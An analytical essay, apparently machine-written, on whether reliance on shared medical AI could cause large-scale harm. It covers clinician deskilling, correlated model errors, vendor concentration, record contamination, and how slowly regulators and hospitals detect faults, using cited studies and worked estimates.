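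Patients may still gain overall. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials may have made such software look better than it was, because the same doctors may have worked both with and without AI, and using it may have made them worse without it. Comparing against facilities that never adopted the software should avoid this problem.

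### Trainees who never learn

An experienced doctor who has become careless may recover with practice, but a trainee who has always had the software may never have developed the skill. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) illustrates this with chest pain. Of nearly 43 million emergency visits for chest pain in the United States, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A doctor seeing such a patient has to think of several explanations and decide which to test first. If software always supplies the first list, trainees practice comparing explanations but not coming up with them.

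The fullest statement of this worry is *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, which Ke, Liu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. It is a Perspective article, which argues for a position, and does not report an experiment on trainees. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls never-skilling "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon", and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

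Cottingham (2026), in a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, lists three ways training with AI could fail: students never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers, they don't learn when to trust an output, and they stop monitoring their own thinking. Developments Today adds "mis-skilling", in which students learn the software's mistakes as facts. Students could end up with what the Perspective calls false proficiency, which is competence that lasts only while the AI is available. According to OnlineMedEd, an education company, supervisors may not be able to tell this from real competence until the AI is unavailable.

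*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls that schools faced a similar fear about calculators and responded by protecting basic arithmetic while teaching more advanced reasoning. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people using a calculator still decide which sum to do, whereas medical AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation. The effect on students may depend largely on how the software is designed. It could build their reasoning skills by questioning them and commenting on their answers, but it would bypass those skills if it gave them the diagnosis.

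The Norwegian trial included less experienced doctors, but all had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. The trial is therefore weak evidence about doctors who learn with the software from their first day. This is the most important gap in the evidence on whether reliance could cause a catastrophe, because a health system cannot fall back on skills that a whole generation of its doctors never learned.

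### Is the clinician a safeguard?

Toro-Tobon objects that "clinician in the loop" oversight, an idea borrowed from engineering, requires clinicians already short of time to find errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. It also moves responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), describes the worst version as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Who's really in the loop?* calls such review "symbolic rather than substantive".

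The experiments support much of this criticism, but they don't show that review is useless. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists rated almost half of the misleading cases correctly. Review that catches some errors is worth having, provided nobody approves a dangerous tool on the assumption that clinicians will catch nearly all of its mistakes.

One proposal is to keep the clinician as a check but improve the conditions of the job. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Gaube and colleagues that names four requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. A nurse with eight patients and a sepsis alarm that sounds all night lacks at least the time to assess each alert. Gaube and colleagues would also divide the work of oversight.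 A radiologist would correct the report on one patient, developers would look for patterns across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer could require retraining. The radiologist would then no longer have to detect a gradual loss of accuracy that is invisible in any single case.

The legal scholar Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined duties for now, but wants regulators eventually to evaluate some AI as independent tools that work safely without constant supervision, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Removing human review can reduce harm. If software makes 2 errors per 1,000 cases and the clinician catches 20% of them, review prevents 0.4 errors. If the clinician also wrongly overrules the software at least once in those 1,000 cases, review does more harm than good, assuming the mistakes are equally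 serious. But a hospital would need a good outcome trial to know that the software is that accurate, and some other way to notice if its accuracy later fell.

Hospitals could also measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting some. A safety team would insert wrong outputs for cases with known answers, record whether the reviewer caught them, and correct any missed ones before they affected care. Waiting for natural errors is too slow, because at 2 errors per 1,000 cases, a reviewer would need to read 50,000 cases to encounter 100. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. Reviewers who see many planted errors will probably become more alert, so the test would overstate their usual catch rate, though the extra alertness may also be good for patients.

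Sánchez suggests two other indicators, how often clinicians disagree with the software and how well they perform without it, though neither has been validated as a measure of safety. Disagreements are easy to record but hard to interpret, since a drop could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians are checking it less carefully. Testing whether clinicians catch errors deliberately added to the software's output would show which is happening.

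In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors protect their skills by practising regularly with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. They think some change in skills is harmless, because a doctor who no longer has to search for every growth can focus on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. But if the software raises detection by 4 percentage points, practising on patients without it would leave adenomas undiscovered in about 40 more people per 1,000 colonoscopies. Simulators and recorded procedures avoid this harm, although a doctor may concentrate harder in a simulator than at the end of a long list of patients.

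Another option is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the software's. This preserves their own first thought, as the *BMJ* article recommends for trainees, and gives them something to compare with the output, but it takes up some of the time the software was meant to save. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers mention such "cognitive-forcing" methods as a possible remedy. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling readers that detection software is fallible helped them find cancers. Trials in ordinary care would be needed to show whether the benefit lasts once readers are used to the warning.

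### Measurements that would settle it

The number of harmful errors that clinicians miss per 1,000 cases matters most for patients. Hospitals could estimate it each year from the software's error rate and the share of planted errors that clinicians catch. The third link would be well supported if the catch rate kept falling faster than the software improved, and much weaker if the number of missed harmful errors fell each year, including in the months after updates.

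Measuring deskilling would require a trial that randomises doctors, as well as their patients, to work with or without AI for some months. All the doctors would then work without it, while researchers tracked their detection rates, workload and inspection time in the first week and over the following months. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 25%, the trial would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The Norwegian researchers took three and a half years to collect about 5,000, so many more hospitals would have to take part.

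Medical schools could randomly assign some groups of trainees to use diagnostic AI from the start and others to use it only after two years of practice. At the end, every student would diagnose patients without AI and then with software that is sometimes wrong. If experienced doctors recover within weeks of losing the software, a hospital could get through an outage by seeing fewer patients for a while, but that would not be enough if students who started with AI remain far behind the others even after months of practice without it.

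## Would errors strike many hospitals at once?

If doctors at one hospital get worse at catching the software's mistakes, only that hospital's patients are at risk. The fourth step in the argument for catastrophe is that hundreds of hospitals rely on the same software, so its mistakes reach patients in all of them at about the same time.

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance every year of a serious hidden fault in its software. If every hospital runs its own system and the faults are independent, they hit about 10 hospitals a year, give or take 3. If all the hospitals share one system, each year there is a 99% chance that none has a fault and a 1% chance that all do. The average is 10 hospitals a year in both cases, but the worst case is much worse with a shared system. If a fault kills five patients in each hospital it hits, separate systems cause around 50 deaths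 almost every year. The shared system causes none in most years and 5,000 in about one year in a hundred.

| Systems in use | Average number of hospitals hit per year | Chance that a fault hits at least 100 in a year | Chance that it hits all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, one per hospital | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10, each in 100 hospitals | 10 | About 10% | Practically zero |
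| 1, in every hospital | 10 | 1% | 1% |

With ten suppliers, a national disaster becomes very unlikely, but a fault that kills 500 people comes along about once a decade.

A shared system could also be safer on average, because a company that sells to 1,000 hospitals can afford more testing than a hospital that builds its own. If better testing cut the yearly chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, average deaths would fall from 50 a year to 10, though a fault would still kill 5,000 people in the year it occurred.

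### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The table assumes that systems from different companies fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models fail independently. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Test | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
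|---|---|---|
| 71 models, about 14,000 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, about 12,000 harder questions | 42% | 13% |

Models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also did so more often. The researchers estimated that, on the first test, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

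A hospital that uses a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it might expect. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the 20% reflects error. But a patient who describes the same symptoms to several chatbots may likewise get fewer independent opinions than it seems.

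Models from different companies also seem to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data or similar training on human feedback could explain this. However, a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even unconnected forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated.

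*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar objection to the exam results. Monoculture means that most decision-makers in a field rely on the same or very similar algorithms. To measure it, researchers have to decide how much agreement they would expect without it. Suppose two unconnected models each diagnose 500 textbook cases and 500 unusual ones, and each misses 5% of the textbook cases and 55% of the unusual ones. Both will miss about 152 of the same cases, nearly all of them unusual, even though the models share no flaw. A simple calculation from each model's overall miss rate of 30% would predict only 90 (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000).

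When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question in the two exam datasets, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide a shared flaw. The researchers had to infer difficulty from how many models failed a question, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the same flaw just looks hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity showed up only after the researchers added other companies' models. They concluded that there was some real monoculture among the larger group of models, which clustered by developer, but they could not tell whether there was any in the smaller group.

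When AI models miss an unusual heart attack, the patient is in danger whether the models share a flaw or the case is hard to diagnose. The cause affects the remedy, because a model from a different company would help only if the flaw were specific to the first model. If doctors would have missed the heart attack too, the software did not make the outcome worse.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites some evidence on how models' errors compare with doctors'. Zöller and colleagues studied 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. A doctor may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, provided the doctor and the model judge independently. In 58 cases from another trial, a model that answered after the doctor repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When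 the model answered first, it listed all of them 3% of the time.

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often its doctors and a model are wrong about the same cases before it adopts the model. In their hypothetical example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 0.7%. A reliable audit would have to be very large. Under the strict limit they suggest, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

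Models can also share blind spots because companies train them on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that when a rare group is missing from that data, training more models on it may not help. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain disease, and a training set contains 10,000 randomly chosen patients. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the disease. If five companies each collect their own set, the chance that all five sets lack the disease is only 0.7%. If they all use the same set, the chance stays at 37%, and they would have to triple the size of the set to reduce it to 5%.

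### When sharing an algorithm does little harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about monoculture. They write mainly about hiring, where critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. But if 90 employers each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Even if a shared algorithm gives every employer the same ranking, the second-ranked applicant can get the next job because the top applicant has already taken one.

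This reply depends on the number of places being fixed. It applies to donor livers and intensive-care beds, but not to most diagnoses. If every hospital's alarm misses the same kind of sepsis patient, nobody else gets a diagnosis instead. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and accept that a shared algorithm could exclude more people where the number of places isn't fixed.

They give more weight to the argument that many algorithms together use more information than one. In their simulations, employers with independent algorithms hired better people than employers who shared an algorithm of the same quality. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the independent estimates did best. A hospital supplier might reduce mistakes by combining several models. The combination would still be one product, though, and a faulty update could reach every customer at once. The simulations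 do not include that risk.

The objection to shared systems that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling fits medicine better than hiring. Suppose software recommends whichever of two drugs for a disease has had better results so far. If the better drug does badly by chance in its first few patients, and every hospital follows the same software, doctors stop prescribing it and nobody finds out that it was better. With several separate systems, some hospitals would probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a single shared system is more likely to miss the better option. They add that the problem shrinks if some people ignore the recommendations or if the system deliberately tries alternatives, as a randomised trial does.

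### How concentrated the market is

A few companies dominate electronic patient records in the United States. In 2025, Epic supplied 43.7% of acute care hospitals, which had 56.9% of the beds, according to figures from the health technology research firm KLAS Research in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health supplied 21.9% of the hospitals and Meditech 14.7%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The total for this market is about 2,700, and US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 under their 2023 merger guidelines. Epic's share is also growing. Only two large health systems chose a new records supplier across all their hospitals in 2025, and both picked Epic.

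In 2024, 80% of US hospitals that used predictive AI got some of it from the company that supplied their health records system. But about half used models they had built themselves, and about half bought from other companies, so two hospitals with the same records system may use quite different tools.

Even the same tool can differ between hospitals, as Epic's retrainable sepsis model does. This limits how far a fault from one hospital's data can spread, but it doesn't limit the spread of a coding error or a poor choice of what the model should predict.

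Hospitals' use of AI note-taking software is concentrated in a few products. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found 12 products in Epic's marketplace in June 2025, and 1,744 Epic hospitals that had adopted at least one. Three of the products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations. If those installations were evenly divided among the three, each would be in more than 450 hospitals.

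For other tools, the available figures give little idea of how many patients depend on each product. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices counts products, but a few of them could be reading most of the scans. There also seems to be no public record of which language model each medical product uses, so a hospital could buy AI advisers from two companies without knowing that both use the same model.

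### Four faults that spread widely

Shared software has already failed across many hospitals and clinics, though usually without AI being the cause.

| Fault | Reach | Duration | Established harm | Was AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US care-management software, studied in 2019 | Unknown; tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year | At least 2013 to 2015 | Sicker Black patients lost places in a care programme; no count of injuries | Yes, a predictive model |
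| English breast-screening invitations, disclosed in 2018 | About 5,000 women, after a first estimate of 450,000 | Several years | Missed invitations; no confirmed count of deaths | No |
| Heart-risk calculator in British general practice, disclosed in 2016 | Up to 300,000 patients, according to press reports | About seven years | Wrong risk scores; no confirmed count of injuries | No |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | At least 759 US hospitals | Mostly hours, sometimes days | Interrupted services; no count of injuries | No |

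The care-management software chose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it used predicted costs to estimate how ill patients would be. American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

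Obermeyer and colleagues studied records from one large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The 200 million patients sometimes cited is an industry estimate for all tools of this kind, not for this product alone. The researchers considered the product typical. Switching to a competitor would not have helped a hospital if the competitor's tool also predicted costs, so having many suppliers does not protect patients from a mistake they all make.

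The breast-screening case shows how wrong a first estimate can be. In May 2018, the health secretary told Parliament that since 2009 a computer fault had left about 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 without their final screening invitation. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported that, by the best estimates at the time, the fault had shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women. By December, an independent review had put the number of women affected at about 5,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. review finds only 5K women missed breast screening*. If the estimate of shortened lives fell in proportion, it would be two or three.

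Officials wrongly told ministers that an algorithm had failed in England's breast screening programme, according to Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*. The real problem was a 2013 document whose rule for when women should get their last invitation did not match how the programme worked. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that nobody had checked whether the computer programs could deliver the new specification. The same kind of mistake could happen when a hospital asks an AI supplier for one thing and the software does another.

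The heart-risk calculator estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe a statin. One supplier's version had produced some wrong scores since 2009, and about a third of English practices used the records system that contained it. Some patients could have missed a useful drug because their score was too low, while others might have taken one they did not need. The regulator considered the risk to patients low. The calculator used a statistical formula, but the error was an ordinary software fault.

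The CrowdStrike outage was easy to notice because a faulty update to the company's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could examine. Most services came back within six hours, though some took more than two days. The study measured disruption to computer services and did not measure effects on patients' health.

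CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers almost all at once. Trying it at ten hospitals first would probably have prevented most of the damage, and an AI supplier could likewise release its own updates to a few hospitals first. But this works best for faults that quickly become obvious, whereas ten hospitals could have used the heart-risk calculator for years without noticing anything wrong.

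The four cases are good evidence that one fault can reach hundreds of hospitals or hundreds of thousands of patients. They are much weaker evidence about how deadly such a fault would be, because wrong risk scores and late invitations do little immediate harm to most people. None of the four has an established death toll in the thousands.

### Errors that stay in the record

Note-taking software can cause new errors even after a hospital switches it off or repairs it, because its earlier mistakes remain in patients' records. Most other software stops causing new errors at that point.

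Suppose a patient tells a doctor that penicillin once gave her sister a rash, and the software writes that the patient is allergic. The doctor signs the note at the end of a busy clinic, and a nurse copies the allergy into the patient's permanent list. Two years later, the patient goes to another hospital with a serious infection, and the doctor there avoids penicillin and uses a less effective drug.

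Doctors are supposed to catch errors in AI-drafted notes. PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale* reports that most systems require a physician to review and edit the note before it enters the permanent record. But even good review misses many errors when there are enough notes. Suppose one product drafts 20 million notes a year, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous false statement, and doctors catch 80% of them. That leaves 4,000 in the records. If each error has a 10% chance of being corrected at each later visit, about a third will remain after ten visits.

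These errors can also affect future software, because companies train and test medical AI on old records. Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones, many of which cancel out across the millions of notes a model learns from. If the note-taking software often leaves out dizziness, a model trained on those notes will count many dizzy patients as not dizzy. A test on past records would not reveal the problem if its answer key came from the same notes.

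There are no good figures on how many AI-written errors remain in real records or injure someone. Human-written notes contain errors too. In a 2020 survey by Bell and colleagues, about one in five patients who had read their doctors' notes reported finding a mistake. AI might reduce the total number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike across hospitals. To limit the damage, hospitals could label AI-drafted text and record which software version wrote it. If someone later found a fault in that version, staff could search for the affected notes instead of rechecking every record.

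### Large-scale harm or catastrophe?

A fault in shared medical AI could plausibly cause large-scale harm. American hospitals admit roughly 35 million patients a year. If Epic's share of admissions matches its share of beds, about 20 million of those patients go to hospitals that use Epic's records system. A fault that seriously injured one in 4,000 of them would injure 5,000 people in a year. Harm that rare would be hard to distinguish from ordinary medical error.

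A catastrophe is much harder to cause this way. To seriously injure two million people in a year, the same fault would have to harm one patient in ten. Doctors would almost certainly notice that something was badly wrong, even if they did not know why. To injure that many over ten years, the fault would have to harm one patient in 100 and survive a decade of updates and replacements. A popular chatbot could reach more people than any hospital supplier, so it could injure as many at a lower rate.

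A catastrophe can also mean damage to health systems that takes years to repair. The CrowdStrike outage fell far short of that because the computers soon came back and hospitals still had staff who could work without the missing services. A similar outage would be far more dangerous if staff had lost that skill, but the evidence for a lasting loss is still weak. False entries in records could take years to remove, but they are unlikely to cripple a whole health system by themselves because doctors can repeat a test or ask the patient again.

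On present evidence, shared errors make large-scale harm a realistic danger. They could lead to catastrophe only if hospitals had also lost the ability to work without the software, or if very frequent injuries somehow went unrecognised for years.

Researchers could test this judgement by running the leading models on the same real patients and comparing their dangerous mistakes with those of unaided doctors. If the models repeatedly missed the same patients, and most doctors would have caught those cases, the danger would be greater than it now appears. If the models' worst mistakes fell on different patients, using several suppliers would offer real protection.

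Regulators could also require companies to disclose which model and version each medical product uses, and how many patients it serves. The risk would look more serious if one model influenced half of a country's diagnoses. Finally, hospitals could switch off their AI tools for a day in a planned drill, with extra staff standing by, and measure how many patients they could still treat safely. If many hospitals could not safely treat half their usual number, and would need years to train enough staff, a long outage could be a catastrophe even if the software had never made a mistake.

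## Would the harm be noticed and the tool withdrawn?

The last step in the argument for catastrophe is that doctors and regulators notice the harm late, when care already depends on the tool. A fault that reaches hundreds of hospitals does little damage if someone finds it and switches the software off the same day.

### The arithmetic of delay

The harm a faulty tool does before anyone stops it is the product of three numbers:

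uses per day × added risk per use × days until someone stops it

The added risk is the number of serious injuries the tool causes minus the number it prevents. Suppose people use a tool a million times a day and it causes one extra serious injury per 100,000 uses. That makes 10 extra injuries a day, or 3,650 if withdrawing the tool takes a year. This is large-scale harm, but it is less than half a per cent of the 795,000 Americans whom diagnostic error kills or disables each year, according to the best-known estimate. That estimate's plausible range spans more than 400,000 people, so nobody could detect 3,650 extra injuries by watching national figures.

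| Added risk per use, at a million uses a day | Stopped after a month | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 365 | 1,825 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 3,650 | 18,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 36,500 | 182,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 365,000 | 1,825,000 |

Only the last figure in the table comes near a catastrophe. A tool that harmful would add almost half as many injuries each year as all diagnostic error causes. Late discovery can easily turn a small fault into large-scale harm, but a catastrophe would require a high injury rate that somehow went unnoticed.

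Injuries caused by the tool are harder to detect if the same injury is common without it. Suppose the tool injures one extra patient in 100,000, and half of the million daily cases go ahead without it as a comparison group. If one patient in 1,000 would have the injury anyway, the tool raises the rate by only 1%, and researchers would need about 160 million cases in each group, or more than ten months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If only one patient in a million would otherwise have the injury, they would need about a million cases in each group, which would take two days. Late diagnosis of sepsis is common even without the tool, so a rise would be hard to detect. The limb defects caused by thalidomide were otherwise rare, but doctors still took years to find the cause because nobody was systematically comparing patients.

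### A precedent from heart medicine

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two new drugs, flecainide and encainide, suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely although nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the US government's heart institute, tested that assumption. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By the measure doctors were using, a drug had therefore worked for everyone in the comparison. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The final totals in NEJM Clinician were 63 of 755 and 26 of 743,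 or one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

A doctor treating these patients would have had little warning. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) found that fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were as common on placebo as on the drugs. A patient could have a steadier heartbeat and feel no worse until they died, and heart attack survivors often die of causes unrelated to any drug. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger. The trial detected it with fewer patients because it had a placebo group. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* adds that some earlier trials had suggested such drugs were lethal, but their results were never reported, for commercial reasons.

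The number of people the drugs killed is still disputed. Thomas Moore claimed in his book *Deadly Medicine* that more than 50,000 people died from taking heart rhythm drugs in two years. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) checked this claim against national death rates. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no rise while flecainide and encainide were popular. They concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

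A rough calculation gives a figure inside that range. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs in April 1989. If all of them had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 11,600 would have died each year. That is probably too high, since many took the drugs for other rhythm problems. Anderson and colleagues tested only whether the new drugs added to national deaths. Total sales of this class of drug were falling slightly before the trial's results came out, so the new drugs partly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also dangerous, the switch would not have raised national deaths. Even after a randomised trial had proved that the drugs killed people, researchers could not tell from national statistics whether the toll was small or enormous.

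The practice ended quickly once the trial had a result. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that a safety board independent of the researchers and manufacturers reviewed the interim data in April 1989. Within weeks, the heart institute announced the deaths, and the FDA and the companies advised against using the drugs for milder rhythm problems. Sales of the drugs fell by 75%. Many doctors were furious that their patients had heard the news on television before they did. The government agencies thought that informing doctors first would have taken months and might have led to more deaths.

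Like these drugs, a sepsis alarm that gets antibiotics started sooner improves a measure, and doctors expect that improvement to save lives. But few AI tools act on the body as directly as a heart drug, so a risk as high as one death in 21 patients is unlikely. A trial would need far more patients to detect a much smaller risk.

### Recalls and injury reports

Most medical AI has no such trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registrations and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. For the others, regulators mostly have to rely on recalls and injury reports to detect harm.

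*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Devices with no reported clinical testing had higher odds of recall than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

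A recall shows that somebody found a fault, but the fault may not have injured anyone, and hospitals often keep using the software while the maker corrects it. The 94% of devices without a recall may have been safe, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find a fault. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that makers fixed through software updates without declaring a recall. The FDA's list leaves out the many tools that never needed its clearance.

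Injury reports are closer to what patients experience, but they are harder to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a February Reuters article republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the three years before its maker added AI to the system, and at least 100 in the four years after. At least ten people were injured, according to the reports. Two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

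Reports therefore arrived about nine times as often after the change. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so it is unclear whether the risk per operation rose. The increase would be alarming if surgeons used the system equally often in both periods, but a ninefold increase in use would fully explain it. The FDA also warns that the reports it receives often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused an injury.

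Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports said that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all sixteen and concluded that its device had missed one event. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion because the company declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

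The FDA also has fewer people to examine such reports and the devices they concern. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit had left or lost their jobs since early 2025. The health department says that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product, and that it is still recruiting.

Incident reports are often poor. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2026) describes a November 2026 study of all kinds of medical devices. The FDA said in 2019 that it had stopped letting companies summarise many incidents in one filing, but it kept allowing this through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of these summaries, the company wrongly recorded only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 others. An AI device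 that injured people could easily have records like these, which would make its pattern of errors hard to reconstruct.

### What hospital staff can report

A nurse can report a mistake only after noticing it and connecting it with the software. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at the MedStar Health hospital group, described a simulation in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error. Three quarters of the doctors missed the error. MedStar lets staff mark an incident as possibly involving AI, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else.

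Suppose the tool from the first example injures 3,650 patients in a year across 300 hospitals. If staff recognise the software's part in a quarter of the injuries and report a tenth of those, they will file about 91 reports. On average, each hospital would file one roughly every three years. Someone would have to collect the reports from all the hospitals before anyone might notice a pattern.

Patients are often the first to notice other kinds of medical error, but they seldom know that a hospital used AI in their care. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, tries to make up for this. Staff can flag AI involvement on the ordinary incident form, and a clinician who knows the technology then helps investigate. Duke also keeps a separate file of odd outputs that have not hurt anyone. This should catch more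 than the incident form alone, though it still depends on somebody noticing a problem.

In August 2026, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, opened its national problem-reporting network to AI errors. Anyone working in health care can report a suspected error confidentially. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate it, and warn hospitals, makers and regulators if they find a danger. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety or risk. About 31% had encountered an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading in the past year, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate national rates, but it is worrying that so many of these respondents did not know whether they had encountered an error.

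A network like this can find unusual faults that a single hospital would dismiss as bad luck. It can't measure how often a tool injures people, because nobody knows how many times the tool was used or how many errors went unreported. A second ECRI project could help. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or budget. For now, the United States has no national measurements of how these devices perform.

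### Chatbots at home

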